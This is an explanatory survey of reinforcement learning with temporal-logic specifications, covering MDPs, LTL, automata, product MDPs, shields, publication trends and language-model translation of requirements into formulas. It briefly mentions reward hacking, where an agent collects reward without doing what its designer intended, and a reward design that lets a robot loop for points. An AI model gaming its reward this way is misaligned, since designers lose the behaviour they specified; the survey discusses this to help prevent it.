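# Deep reinforcement learning with formal logic constraints: methods, guarantees and the growth of the field

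## Reinforcement learning, temporal logic and automata

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns how to act by trial and error. At each step the agent takes an action, its surroundings change, and it receives a number called the reward. Training pushes the agent towards actions that maximise the total reward. Researchers used reinforcement learning to train the Go program AlphaGo, and AI companies use it to train large language models.

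A good reward is hard to write. A single number per step is a poor way to express an instruction such as "do these two things in this order, and keep off the wet floor the whole time". Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification*, also point to reward hacking, where an agent collects reward without doing what its designer meant. Computer scientists had long faced a similar problem with ordinary software and addressed it with formal logic, which lets an engineer state exactly what a program must do. Deep reinforcement learning with formal logic constraints borrows this practice. A designer writes the requirement, or specification, as a formula. Software then usually translates the formula into a small machine that tracks the agent's progress as it learns.

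### States, actions and return

The standard model of an agent's surroundings is the Markov decision process (MDP), which *DeepLTL* (Jackermeier and Abate, 2024) defines as a tuple (S, A, P, μ, r, γ). For a robot on a 12 × 9 grid of office floor, S is the set of states (the 108 cells) and A is the set of actions (up, down, left and right). P(s′ | s, a) is the probability of landing in state s′ after taking action a in state s, μ gives the probabilities of the starting states, r(s, a, s′) is the reward, and γ is the discount factor, which is at least 0 and less than 1. "Markov" means that the next state and the reward depend on the present state and action, not on anything earlier.

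A policy π assigns to each state a probability distribution over actions. Running it produces a trajectory of states, actions and rewards, and the discounted return of that trajectory is

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

The agent tries to find a policy π with the highest expected return. The value function V^π(s) is the expected return when the agent starts in state s and follows π.

Discounting keeps the infinite sum finite and favours early rewards. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, gives an example with γ = 0.99, where a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 if it arrives after 15 steps and 0.84 after 17. One can also read 1 − γ as the probability that the process ends at the next step. With steps of a tenth of a second, an agent with γ = 0.95 then effectively plans about two seconds ahead. A finite horizon is a poor match for a requirement like "never", which has no time limit.

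The agent does not know P, so it has to learn from experience. Q-learning, a classic method, keeps a table with one entry q(s, a) for each state and action, which makes 432 entries for the grid. Each entry estimates the return from taking a in s and acting optimally afterwards. After each step, the method moves the entry for that state and action a little towards r + γ max q(s′, a′), the reward received plus the discounted value of the best next action. If the agent keeps trying every action in every state, the table converges to the true values, and the best policy is to take the action with the highest value in each state.

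A robot with a camera has far too many states for a table. "Deep" reinforcement learning replaces the table with a neural network with many layers. Deep Q-networks (DQN) do this for Q-learning, while methods such as proximal policy optimisation (PPO) train a network that outputs the policy itself. As Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2020) point out in *Reward Machines*, DQN lacks tabular Q-learning's guarantee of converging to an optimal policy. A deep agent may therefore not learn the right policy, even if a theorem proves that the reward's optimal policy is the right one.

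### Why "first coffee, then the office" needs memory

Toro Icarte and colleagues introduced the office grid, which has served as a test case ever since. The robot must visit the coffee machine and then the office. Parac, Nodari and colleagues (2026) trace one short solution in *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments*. The robot starts in cell (4, 6), steps left to the coffee machine at (3, 6), returns to (4, 6), and moves down two cells to the office at (4, 4).

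The robot should receive a reward of 1 for the last step only because it fetched coffee earlier. A robot that walks straight down from (4, 6) without fetching coffee makes the same last move and should receive nothing. A reward that depends only on the current position and action would be the same in both cases.

Changing the reward values does not help. If the designer gives a reward of 1 at the office and ends the episode there, the robot skips the coffee. If she adds 0.5 for every arrival at the coffee machine, then with γ = 0.99 a robot that steps on and off the machine forever collects about 25, against less than 2 for a delivery. A policy based only on position has the same problem as the reward, because it cannot distinguish two visits to the same cell. On the route above, the robot passes through (4, 6) twice and has to go left the first time and down the second.

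Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) proved a more general limit in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*. They defined a task as a set of acceptable policies, an ordering of policies, or an ordering of trajectories, and showed that each kind includes tasks no Markov reward can capture. In one example, with two states and two actions in each, the designer accepts every policy except the one that takes the second action in both states. Any reward that makes the three acceptable policies optimal also makes the forbidden one optimal, because each of its choices already belongs to an optimal policy. These tasks are not logical formulas, and the result does not establish how often such cases arise in practice. The coffee task, by contrast, fails only because the state lacks a piece of information, and adding that information fixes it.

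### Atomic propositions, traces and temporal logic

An atomic proposition is a statement that is either true or false in a given state. The robot example has three: c, "at the coffee machine"; o, "in the office"; and w, "on the wet floor". The labelling function L takes a state and returns the set of propositions that are true there, so L(3, 6) = {c}, and an ordinary cell gets the empty set {}. In some papers, the label depends on the whole step (s, a, s′). The trace of a trajectory is its sequence of labels L(s₀), L(s₁), L(s₂) and so on. The coffee route above has the trace {}, {c}, {}, {}, {o}.

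Linear temporal logic (LTL) makes statements about infinite traces. Its roots in computing lie in work by Pnueli (1977), in *The Temporal Logic of Programs*, who wanted to reason about programs such as operating systems, which are not supposed to halt and so have no final output to check. Jackermeier and Abate give the syntax in one line:

φ ::= true | a | φ ∧ ψ | ¬φ | X φ | φ U ψ

Here a is any atomic proposition, ∧ means "and", and ¬ means "not". Each formula is true or false at each position of a trace:

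- a holds at position i if the label at i contains a.
- X φ ("next") holds at i if φ holds at i + 1.
- φ U ψ ("until") holds at i if ψ holds at some position j ≥ i, and φ holds at every position from i up to j − 1.
- F φ ("eventually") abbreviates true U φ: φ holds now or at some later position.
- G φ ("always") abbreviates ¬F¬φ: φ holds now and at every later position.

A trace satisfies a formula if the formula holds at position 0. Signal temporal logic (STL) adds time bounds to the temporal operators and applies them to real-valued signals.

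The robot's full job is to fetch coffee, then reach the office, and never enter the wet floor:

F(c ∧ F o) ∧ G ¬w

The nesting matters because F c ∧ F o would accept a robot that visits the office first and the coffee machine afterwards. F(c ∧ F o) requires a position where c holds and where o holds either then or later. It still allows an extra visit to the office before the coffee. G ¬w requires w to be false at every step, including those after the delivery.

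Moves can have random effects, so one policy can produce different traces. The satisfaction probability Pr(π ⊨ φ), the probability that a run of policy π satisfies the specification φ, is the natural measure of the policy's success.

### Safety and liveness

If the robot breaks G ¬w, one half of the coffee formula, it does so at a definite step, and nothing afterwards can undo it. A violation of the other half, F(c ∧ F o), has no such step, because even after a thousand steps without coffee, the robot might still fetch some.

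Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, formalized this contrast by treating a property as a set of infinite sequences. P is a safety property if every infinite sequence outside P has a finite beginning that cannot be extended to a sequence in P. P is a liveness property if every finite sequence can be extended to a sequence in P. They also proved that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. The coffee formula is already split into these two parts. "Until" also combines them, since φ U ψ requires that ψ eventually holds (liveness) and that φ holds until it does (safety).

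The definition of liveness concerns abstract sequences and ignores what the robot can physically do, so F o is a liveness property even in a building where the office is locked. Adding a deadline to "eventually" produces a safety property. "Deliver the coffee within 50 steps" is one, because at step 51 a failure is evident and permanent. Experiments run for a finite number of steps, so a test can show that a robot has broken G ¬w or missed a deadline, but it cannot by itself refute an "eventually" with no deadline.

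### The coffee task as an automaton

A finite automaton tracks progress on a formula with a fixed number of states, which avoids rechecking the formula against the whole history at every step. It consists of a set of states Q, a starting state q₀, a transition function δ that takes the current state and the latest label and returns the next state, and a set of accepting states.

The coffee formula needs four states. The automaton begins in "start" and stays there until it reads c, which takes it to "has coffee". From there o takes it to "delivered". In any of these three states, w sends it to "violated", and it never leaves "violated" again. On this grid the three places are separate, so only four labels occur:

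| Current state | reads {} | reads {c} | reads {o} | reads {w} |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| start | start | has coffee | start | violated |
| has coffee | has coffee | has coffee | delivered | violated |
| delivered | delivered | delivered | delivered | violated |
| violated | violated | violated | violated | violated |

(If the coffee machine stood inside the office, the label {c, o} would lead from "start" straight to "delivered".)

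On the good trace {}, {c}, {}, {}, {o}, after which the robot waits in the office, the automaton goes through the states start, has coffee, has coffee, has coffee, delivered, and remains in "delivered". If the robot instead takes a short cut across the wet floor, the trace is {}, {c}, {w}, {}, {o}, and the automaton goes through start, has coffee, violated, violated, violated. The robot still delivers the coffee, but the run fails at the third label.

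LTL traces are infinite, so acceptance cannot depend on a final state. Instead, a Büchi automaton accepts a trace if the run visits an accepting state infinitely often. Here the only accepting state is "delivered", and its only exit leads to "violated", so an accepted run must reach "delivered" and stay there. If a robot picks up coffee and then stands still forever, its run never reaches "violated", but the automaton still rejects the trace because the run never reaches "delivered".

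The reward machine that Toro Icarte and colleagues designed for the original office task stops at delivery and gives a reward of 1, so any damage the robot does afterwards doesn't reduce its reward. This design suits tasks with a natural end. For such tasks, *Do It for HER* (2026) uses LTLf, a variant of LTL for finite traces.

Alpern and Schneider (1986), in *Recognizing Safety and Liveness*, showed how to extract a safety property and a liveness property from a deterministic Büchi automaton. The safety automaton is built by deleting every state from which no accepting state is reachable and making all the others accepting. For the robot, this removes "violated" and leaves an automaton that accepts exactly the traces without w. The liveness automaton is built with the same deletion, but every transition that has lost its target is sent to a new accepting state that the run never leaves.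 It accepts any trace in which the robot either delivers the coffee or steps on the wet floor. A trace that both automata accept therefore delivers the coffee without stepping on the wet floor.

Every LTL formula has an equivalent automaton, but some have no equivalent deterministic Büchi automaton. One example is F G o, "eventually the robot stays in the office forever". Much of the field therefore uses limit-deterministic Büchi automata (LDBAs). Finite automata also cannot count without limit, so none can check that a robot has made exactly as many deliveries as pickups when the number of pickups has no bound.

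### The product MDP

The automaton's state is just the piece of information that the coffee reward was missing. The product MDP adds it to the robot's own state. A product state is a pair (s, q), with s the cell and q the automaton state, and the transition probabilities are

P((s′, q′) | (s, q), a) = P(s′ | s, a) if q′ = δ(q, L(s′)), and 0 otherwise.

The grid has 108 cells and the automaton four states, so the product has at most 432 states, and its Q-learning table has 1,728 entries, compared with 432 for the plain grid. But the product separates the two visits to cell (4, 6) into different states, so the robot can go left in ((4, 6), start) and down in ((4, 6), has coffee). A reward for entering "delivered" is an ordinary Markov reward again. The policy also needs no further memory. *Efficient Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Temporal Logic Specifications* (2026) notes that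 in its setting a deterministic policy that depends only on the current pair is enough.

Papers differ on which state's label the automaton reads at each step. In the formula above and in *Efficient Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Temporal Logic Specifications*, it reads the label of the state the robot has just entered. In Jackermeier and Abate's definition, it reads the label of the state the robot is leaving, so it lags one step behind. Under the first convention, the designer has to feed in the starting state's label separately, or starting on the wet floor won't count as a violation.

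The product need not be built in full. Jackermeier and Abate update q with each new label while the agent runs, which makes the construction usable with neural networks and continuous states. According to *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026), most methods for learning LTL tasks work in a product of this kind.

The use of temporal logic to specify rewards predates deep learning. In *Rewarding Behaviors*, Bacchus, Boutilier and Grove (1996) wanted to reward a robot for bringing coffee only if someone had asked for it. They wrote rewards in a temporal logic that refers to the past, because they held that a reward should depend on what has already happened. The coffee task then becomes a formula that is true when coffee is delivered now and was requested at some earlier time. Their algorithm attached to each state a formula recording the relevant history,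 which produced an equivalent MDP that standard methods could solve. Previously, designers had to devise the extra state variables by hand, and it took some skill to keep the resulting MDP small.

### Reward or restriction

A formula can influence learning through the reward. The simplest scheme gives a reward of 1 whenever the automaton is in an accepting state and 0 otherwise. This covers both halves of the coffee formula, since a robot that enters "violated" can never receive a reward again. But the robot learns to avoid the wet floor only by stepping on it, perhaps many times. The policy with the highest return also may not be the one most likely to satisfy the formula. Suppose a five-step route to delivery carries a 5% risk of slipping onto the wet floor, and a fifteen-step route carries none. With a single reward of 1 on delivery and γ = 0.99, the risky route is worth about 0.90 and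 the safe one 0.86, so the learner chooses the risky route. Jackermeier and Abate deliberately accept this kind of trade-off because they want policies that finish quickly.

The other way is to limit the available actions. If the robot stands next to the wet floor, a component outside the policy can block the move that leads onto it, both during and after training. This component is called a shield when it is built from a safety property and a model or an estimate of risk. Blocking moves into "violated" does not help with the liveness half, since a robot that never moves satisfies G ¬w. Restrictions can also direct behavior toward the goal. Manganaris and colleagues describe a system that translates natural-language instructions into Büchi automata and confines a planner to actions on paths that reach accepting states. Both kinds of restriction depend on knowing where an action leads. Looking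 one step ahead is enough to keep the robot dry on the office grid, where every move goes as intended, but on a slippery floor the last safe choice may come several steps before the puddle.

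## How far the field has grown, and why

Researchers often describe the use of logic in reinforcement learning as a fast-growing field. Yu, Ye and Zhuo (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning with Knowledge Representation and Reasoning*, write of "rapidly growing interest", and the undated student review *In-depth analysis of Reinforcement Learning and Formal Logic* reports an increase over the previous three to four years, but neither gives a count. Several groups have counted papers in neighbouring fields, where growth looks modest or uneven. Nobody appears to have published a count of papers on logic-based reinforcement learning.

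### Publication counts

Newcomb and Ochoa (2026), in *Formal methods for safety-critical machine learning*, reviewed research that uses formal methods to make machine learning safer. They searched four digital libraries (IEEE Xplore, ACM, ScienceDirect and Springer) for papers from January 2020 to June 2025 and got 916 results. After reading titles and abstracts, they kept 46:

| 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 (to June) |
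|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 7 | 16 | 5 | 8 |

They call the output "steady", but it rises eightfold and then falls by more than two thirds. If the second half of 2025 matched the first, the year would equal the 2023 peak. But a single conference can shift numbers this small, so they do not establish a trend in either direction.

The review also misses most of the work on logical rewards. Its main search string required a term such as "safety-critical" and either "testing" or "traditional verification", and Newcomb and Ochoa dropped any paper that did not mention "formal methods" or "formal verification". Shielding is one of their eight categories, but several of the others concern analyzing trained neural networks. The four libraries also leave out the proceedings of major machine-learning conferences, including ICML, where the first paper on reward machines appeared, AAAI, where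 the first on shielding appeared, and ICLR, where DeepLTL appeared.

In *Revisiting Formal Methods for Autonomous Robots*, Azaiez, Anisi and colleagues (2025) surveyed a broader range of work. They searched IEEE Xplore, the ACM library and Google Scholar for work from 2007 to 2024 and narrowed 20,764 results to 181 papers. In 31 of these, researchers applied formal methods to a component based on machine learning or a similar technique. The number of such papers has risen since 2018, but there were at most six in 2024.

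This count has different limitations. The learned component does not have to be a reinforcement learning policy, but the system has to be fitted to a physical platform, which rules out work that uses only the office grid. The search terms included "model checking" and "theorem proving" but neither "reinforcement learning" nor "temporal logic". The tool that exported the Google Scholar results also stopped at 999 results.

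A much larger count, from *Deep Learning Formal Models* (Boukhari, Choutri and colleagues, 2024), is misleading because it in effect tracks deep learning as a whole. The paper reports 16,207 documents in the Scopus database, with yearly totals rising from 231 in 2017 to 3,283 in 2023. The search query accepted any paper on deep neural networks that contained the word "performance", even if it had nothing to do with formal methods. The most cited results include papers on image segmentation and image denoising, and none of the ten most frequent keywords comes from logic or verification.

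Neuro-symbolic AI, which combines neural networks with symbolic reasoning, is not a good substitute either. *Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Zhang and Sheng, 2024) classifies 191 studies by how easily a person can understand the resulting system. One category contains 74 studies, only four of them listed under reinforcement learning.

Papers in this field are hard to count accurately, partly because research in the reverse direction, which uses AI to help people carry out formal methods, shares the same vocabulary. *Application of AI to formal methods* (Stock, Dunkelau and Mashkoor, 2024) studied that research, collecting 457 publications from more than 50 years and analysing 189 from 2019 to 2023. The searches kept returning papers that apply formal methods to AI, because most of the likely search phrases fit both directions.

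A better measure would be the share of all reinforcement learning papers, in machine-learning conferences and preprints, that use terms such as "reward machine" or "shielding". Machine learning grew so quickly over these years that the number of such papers could rise even if their share stayed flat.

### From 2014 to 2026

Roboticists were already using temporal logic to plan robot movements in 2005, but their planners did not learn. Two papers from 2014 brought learning to MDPs with temporal logic specifications. Fu and Topcu's paper, cited in *Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Temporal Logic Objectives* (2024), offers a "probably approximately correct" guarantee, meaning that after a bounded amount of experience, the learned policy is very likely to be close to the best one. In the other, cited in *Accelerated Reinforcement Learning for Temporal Logic Control Objectives* (2022),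 a team that included Sanjit Seshia built the product MDP from an LTL formula and derived the reward from the automaton's acceptance condition. Aksaray and colleagues applied Q-learning to signal temporal logic in 2016.

Two of the field's standard tools date from 2018. *Using Reward Machines for High-Level Task Specification and Decomposition in Reinforcement Learning* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2018) introduced reward machines, finite-state machines that give reward as a task advances. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2018) proposed a shield that corrects the agent's choice only when it would violate a temporal logic specification.

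In 2019 researchers connected these ideas more closely to standard automata theory. *Control Synthesis from Linear Temporal Logic Specifications using Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2019) is one of several papers that derive rewards from Büchi automata, so that an agent can learn never-ending tasks without a model of its environment. In *LTL and Beyond* (2019), Camacho, Toro Icarte and colleagues proposed reward machines as a common form into which software could translate several formal languages. A designer could then write a task in whichever of those languages suited it.

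Much of the work since 2023 relaxes assumptions behind earlier methods. An agent trained for one formula normally has to be retrained when the formula changes, but Jackermeier and Abate's DeepLTL trains one policy for many formulas. Early shields needed a model of the environment. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) and *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) address settings where no exact model is available. Parac and colleagues drop the assumption that the labels are always correct.

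Other researchers have made reward machines more expressive. *Expressive Reward Synthesis with the Runtime Monitoring Language* (2025) cites versions that count, handle numbers or use a stack as memory. It also cites RMLGym, a software framework for formal reward machines. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) offers a comparable tool for shields. Such shared software suggests that there are now enough users to justify building it, although it gives little indication of how many there are.

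### What the surveys treat as central

Surveys from 2023 and 2026 differ in what they mean by logic. *Logic + Reinforcement Learning + Deep Learning* (Bueff and Belle, 2023) focuses on inductive logic programming, a technique that finds general rules from examples. In its introductory example, a program starts with facts about who is inside a car and who is wearing clothes, along with examples of passengers and non-passengers, and learns that anything inside a car with clothing on is a passenger. In reinforcement learning, the technique can produce a policy made of logical rules that a person can read, while the agent still learns from an ordinary reward.

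Yu and colleagues sort the literature by whether logic is meant to improve efficiency, generalisation, or safety and interpretability. Reward machines come under efficiency, because they split a task into stages that the agent can learn separately.

By contrast, Manganaris and colleagues organise their 2026 survey around the specification. Its two halves cover training a policy with the specification and verifying that the policy satisfies it, and both rely on temporal logic and automata. Newcomb and Ochoa's review from the same year is also about guarantees, but for machine learning in general.

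Temporal logic was already central to Liao's *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning with Temporal Logic Rewards* and to *Specification-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (2022), which defines the value of a policy as its probability of producing an acceptable sequence of labels. Bueff and Belle come from a different research tradition, which was still active in 2023. It would therefore be too simple to conclude that the field moved from learned rules to temporal logic in three years.

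Surveys within robotics are a fairer comparison. Manganaris and colleagues discuss two from 2019. One covered formal methods for autonomous robots but mostly left out systems based on deep learning, and the other covered optimisation-based controllers but not learned ones. By 2026 there was enough work on learned robot policies for a long survey on that subject alone.

### Possible causes

None of these surveys tests why researchers took up logic. The main evidence is timing and the reasons authors give in their papers. Those stated reasons are weak evidence, because authors have to motivate their work somehow. The rise of deep reinforcement learning fits the timing best, and existing automata theory explains much of the form the new methods took.

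Manganaris and colleagues trace deep learning's progress from superhuman game playing in 2015 to robotic manipulation and then to more general robot controllers. Reward machines and shields followed in 2018. Azaiez and colleagues' robot count begins to rise in the same year, and they suggest a link with the rise of machine learning. A plausible reason, given in the abstract of Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues' *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, is that reinforcement learning became popular and successful but offered no safety guarantees during or after training. Deep learning probably brought a much larger audience to an existing idea. It cannot have started the field, because Bacchus and colleagues wrote rewards in temporal logic in 1996, and the 2014 papers came before most of deep reinforcement learning's successes.

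Authors most readily cite the difficulty of writing rewards by hand as their reason for using logic. Yu and colleagues add that hand-written rewards make it hard to reuse what an agent has learned. An agent that can deliver coffee and mail to the office should not have to learn from scratch to deliver coffee or mail, and a formula makes the shared parts of the two tasks explicit. These are good reasons to use logic, but they do not explain why more people would use it after 2018, since Bacchus and colleagues faced much the same difficulty in the 1990s. The problem may have become more pressing as agents became able to attempt longer tasks, but nobody has measured that.

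Researchers could reuse a great deal of existing automata theory. Hasanbeig, Kroening and Abate (2023), for example, generate their reward from a limit-deterministic automaton, a type that theorists had already developed. Researchers could also use existing software. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* cites PRISM, a program that computes the probability that a system satisfies a formula, and COOL-MC, which combines reinforcement learning with such checks. Parac and colleagues cite Stable-Baselines3, a library of ready-made reinforcement learning algorithms. But version 4.0 of PRISM dates from 2011, years before the 2018 papers, so logic software alone cannot account for the timing. Reliable learning libraries came later, and having both probably made it much easier to try an idea.

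Demand from robotics and driving is harder to assess, because there is more evidence that researchers expect it than that customers already use these methods. Manganaris and colleagues point to household robots, autonomous vehicles and medical assistants, all of which work close to people. Azaiez and colleagues note that some standards recommend or require formal methods, and two robotics conferences, IROS and ICRA, are among the five venues that published the most papers in their sample. Companies also take part in the research. Hasanbeig was at Microsoft Research and Kroening was partly at Amazon when they wrote their paper, and the Chinese delivery company Meituan supported the survey by Yu and colleagues. However, Toro Icarte's group tested early reward machines in small simulated worlds such as the office grid, and Newcomb and Ochoa still list limited real-world validation as a gap.

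Public money supports some of the work. The US National Science Foundation and the European Research Council supported *Verification-Guided Shielding for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Corsi, Amir and colleagues, 2024). The National Science Foundation also supported Newcomb and Ochoa, and China's National Natural Science Foundation supported Yu and colleagues. The acknowledgements in these papers show that the grants paid for the work, but the same researchers might have done similar work without them. Two government programmes have closely related aims: Safeguarded AI, run by the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), and the neuro-symbolic programme of the US defence research agency DARPA. Both began in the 2020s, too late to have caused the advances of 2014 to 2019, and neither appears in the acknowledgements of these three papers.

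Language models that can draft formulas also came too late to explain the early growth. As late as 2023, according to Stock and colleagues, researchers who applied AI to formal methods concentrated on theorem proving and paid less attention to other tasks, including turning ordinary language into formal models. Language models could matter more from now on, because someone who can describe a task in English and check a drafted formula needs less training in logic than someone who has to write the formula alone. They still need to know enough to notice when a draft has F c ∧ F o where it should have F(c ∧ F o).

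## Writing the requirement as a formula

A designer has to choose a language before writing a formula. The choice depends mainly on whether the task ends and whether the requirement concerns yes-or-no facts or measured quantities. It also limits which learning methods she can use.

### Choosing a language

| Language | Example requirement | Usual route to a policy |
|---|---|---|
| LTL | "Keep returning to the office forever" | Translate into a Büchi automaton, often an LDBA, and reward visits to accepting states |
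| LTLf | "Fetch coffee, bring it to the office, then stop" | Translate into a deterministic finite automaton and use it as a reward machine |
| STL | "Stay half a metre from the wet floor for the next 60 seconds" | Reward robustness, the STL score of a run |
| Automaton written directly | "Be at the coffee machine on every second step" | Use it as a reward machine if the task ends; otherwise reward visits to accepting states |

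LTL and LTLf use the same operators, but the same formula can mean different things in each. Over an infinite trace, GF c ("always eventually c") requires the robot to visit the coffee machine infinitely often. Over a finite trace, "eventually c" must hold even at the last step, so c itself must hold there. GF c is then true of exactly the traces that end at the coffee machine, and so is FG c. A robot can therefore satisfy a "patrol" written as GF c in LTLf by going to the machine once and finishing there.

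In STL, an atomic proposition compares a measured quantity with a threshold. Manganaris and colleagues note that STL's continuous-time requirements do not fit easily into automata, so researchers account for past states in other ways. One method adds the last n states to the agent's current state, and another scores each episode as a whole.

Automata that read infinite traces are strictly more expressive than LTL. For example, an automaton with a few states can check that the robot is at the coffee machine at steps 0, 2, 4 and so on, whatever it does in between, but no LTL formula can. Reward machines also let the designer set a different reward for each transition. But automata are harder to change by hand. Adding "keep off the wet floor" to an LTL formula takes one more clause, ∧ G ¬w, but adding it to an automaton takes a new transition from nearly every state. For most tasks, it is easier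 to write the formula and let software build the automaton.

### Five common requirements

| Requirement | Formula | Can a finite run confirm it? | Can a finite run refute it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching: get to the office | F o | Yes | No |
| Avoiding: never enter the wet floor | G ¬w | No | Yes |
| Recurrence: keep returning to the coffee machine | GF c | No | No |
| Persistence: at some point, settle in the office for good | FG o | No | No |
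| Response: after every visit to the coffee machine, reach the office | G(c → F o) | No | No |

A finite run is not enough to determine whether the response formula holds. A robot that has not yet reached the office may still do so, and one that has reached the office after every coffee stop so far may stop for coffee again and never return to the office. A deadline for reaching the office would make the requirement a safety property, as it did for a single delivery.

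Real specifications combine these forms. Guo, İşik and colleagues (2026), in *SpecRLBench*, a benchmark for agents that follow LTL formulas, place a robot among coloured zones and give it tasks such as

GF blue ∧ G(blue → F green) ∧ G ¬(yellow ∨ magenta).

The robot must keep returning to blue, go to green after each visit, and never touch yellow or magenta. Other tasks use "until" to impose a temporary ban. The formula ¬green U ((blue ∨ magenta) ∧ (¬green U yellow)) requires the robot to avoid green until it has reached first blue or magenta, and then yellow.

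### Well-formed but wrong

A robot that stands still and never fetches coffee satisfies G(c → F o), because an implication is true whenever its left side is false. Training will not correct this, because standing still already satisfies the formula with probability 1. The formula also accepts a robot that visits the coffee machine ten times and the office once at the end. The benchmark formula above avoids the first problem, because GF blue requires the robot to keep triggering the response. For a single delivery, F(c ∧ F o) is a better choice.

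Some formulas are impossible for any policy to satisfy. Suppose a designer wants to stop the robot loitering at the coffee machine and adds G ¬c to the delivery task. No trace satisfies F(c ∧ F o) ∧ G ¬c, so every policy has a satisfaction probability of 0. The agent therefore never receives the reward for reaching an accepting state and has nothing to learn from. The same happens with F(c ∧ o) on the office grid, which is logically satisfiable but requires the robot to be at the coffee machine and the office at once, and they are in different cells. Some learning methods don't assume that the formula can be satisfied and look for the policy that violates it least.

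Missing brackets can also change a formula's meaning. In one figure, Manganaris and colleagues print a rule for a conference room as G busy → ¬C, where C means the robot is in the room. Under the usual conventions, this means that if the room is busy forever, the robot is not in it at the first step. The intended rule is G(busy → ¬C).

Such mistakes are common even among people who know the logic. In *Little Tricky Logic*, Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022) asked university students and 29 researchers with some experience of LTL to turn English sentences into formulas. The students got 47% wrong and the researchers 28%, although each researcher answered only two of these questions. The most common mistake was a missing "always", as in G(x → y) for a sentence that needed G(x → G y). The researchers were better at reading formulas, misinterpreting 15% of those they had to put into English.

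### Checks before training

A designer can test a formula on short traces, as a programmer tests a function. Suppose the robot should visit the coffee machine and then the office, and the designer has three candidate formulas. Each trace below continues forever with empty labels.

| Trace | Should it pass? | F c ∧ F o | G(c → F o) | F(c ∧ F o) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| {c}, {o} | Yes | Passes | Passes | Passes |
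| {o}, {c} | No | Passes | Fails | Fails |
| {}, {} | No | Fails | Passes | Fails |

If she tested only the successful run, she would accept all three. The two bad runs each expose one wrong formula.

Software can also find problems that the designer did not think to test. To check satisfiability, it translates the formula into a Büchi automaton and searches for a reachable loop through an accepting state. If none exists, no trace satisfies the formula. The same search on the negated formula shows whether every trace satisfies the original, in which case the formula is equally useless for training. If the designer has a model of the environment, she can search the product of the model and the automaton, which would also catch the problem with F(c ∧ o).

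To look for trivial satisfaction, a designer can add the condition that the trigger, c, never occurs and run the satisfiability check again. The resulting formula, G(c → F o) ∧ G ¬c, is satisfiable, and a robot that stands still satisfies it. A quicker check is to score a do-nothing policy before training starts.

These checks do not catch every error. In their study, Greenman and colleagues often saw the formula G(Red) U ¬Red, written about a panel of lights. The formula holds on any trace where the red light is off at the start, because "until" then requires nothing of its left side. It is therefore satisfiable, although they call it unsatisfiable, and a satisfiability check would not flag it. It would fail on a test trace in which the light starts on and later goes off, which would alert the designer.

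Careful reading often fails to catch a faulty specification. In *STL*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) showed 62 people STL specifications for a grid version of capture the flag and asked whether each one guaranteed a win for the blue team. Participants chose from three possible answers and were right 45% of the time. They did well on specifications that worked but were usually wrong about those that could let blue lose, which are the ones a reviewer most needs to catch. Participants familiar with formal methods did somewhat better but tended to be overconfident. Replacing the raw formula with English text or a decision tree made no significant difference.

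### Translation by language models

Language models can now write many of these formulas from instructions in plain language. In *Efficient Natural Language to Temporal Logic Translation for Real-Time Physical AI*, Schön, Banse and colleagues (2026) compared two large models with their own small translator, which runs on a Raspberry Pi. They counted an answer as correct only if it was logically equivalent to a reference formula, which they checked with the program Spot. They ran each large model once.

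| Test set | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6 Astra | Small translator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 678 robot instructions naming places and objects | 91.0% | 88.5% | 80.0% |
| 1,992 sentences with unfamiliar nested formulas | 74.0% | 73.3% | 66.3% |
| 599 commands for a mine rover | 97.2% | 96.2% | 95.4% |

The small translator chooses from fixed options instead of generating text. For example, it answers yes or no to "Must the robot never go to a certain place?", and ordinary software assembles the formula from its choices. For nested formulas, it chooses one symbol at a time. This makes every output well-formed, but a third of its answers on the nested sentences were wrong.

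An earlier experiment shows more clearly how translations fail. In *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic*, Newcomb and Ochoa (2026) had six models, all since superseded, each translate 15 requirements from software documents five times. First-try accuracy ranged from 63% to 83%. They recorded only two syntax errors among the 450 formulas. Much more common were formulas that left out part of the requirement (32 cases), used a badly formed proposition (29), could be true when the requirement was violated (23) or lacked a temporal operator (18).

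The hardest requirement allowed a manual override except under two conditions, and the models got it right in only 17% of attempts. They typically wrote that if neither condition holds, the override is permitted. When one of the conditions does hold, the left side of that implication is false, so the formula is true even if the override is used, which the requirement was meant to forbid. The implication in G(c → F o) is true for the same reason when c is false.

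Several results suggest that the designer should fix the list of atomic propositions before asking for a formula. *Verifiable Natural Language to Linear Temporal Logic Translation* (2025) tested three older systems end to end and found accuracies between 26% and 60%. The systems handled the logical structure well but often failed to match phrases to the right propositions. Parac and Ardon (2026), in *RM-VLM*, had a language model write reward machines for 12 tasks, such as visiting a red, a green and then a blue triangle. The model produced a machine equivalent to the expert's in all 120 runs when it was given the propositions, and in 114 of 120 when it also had to invent them.

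The six failures were malformed machines, which software can detect. But the tasks were short, and Parac and Ardon trained their policies on the expert-written machines, so their results do not show how much harm an undetected mistake would do.

In *ARM-FM*, Creus Castanver, Mohamed and colleagues (2025) trained agents on reward machines generated by a language model, which also wrote the code for the labelling function. A second model criticises each draft, and a person can approve or correct it. The agents solved several long tasks on which agents without the machines made no progress. In a separate test on 1,000 tasks, larger models wrote correct machines and code more reliably, although another language model judged correctness. In *LTLGuard* (2026), small models did best with both a tool that enforces correct syntax and relevant worked examples in the prompt.

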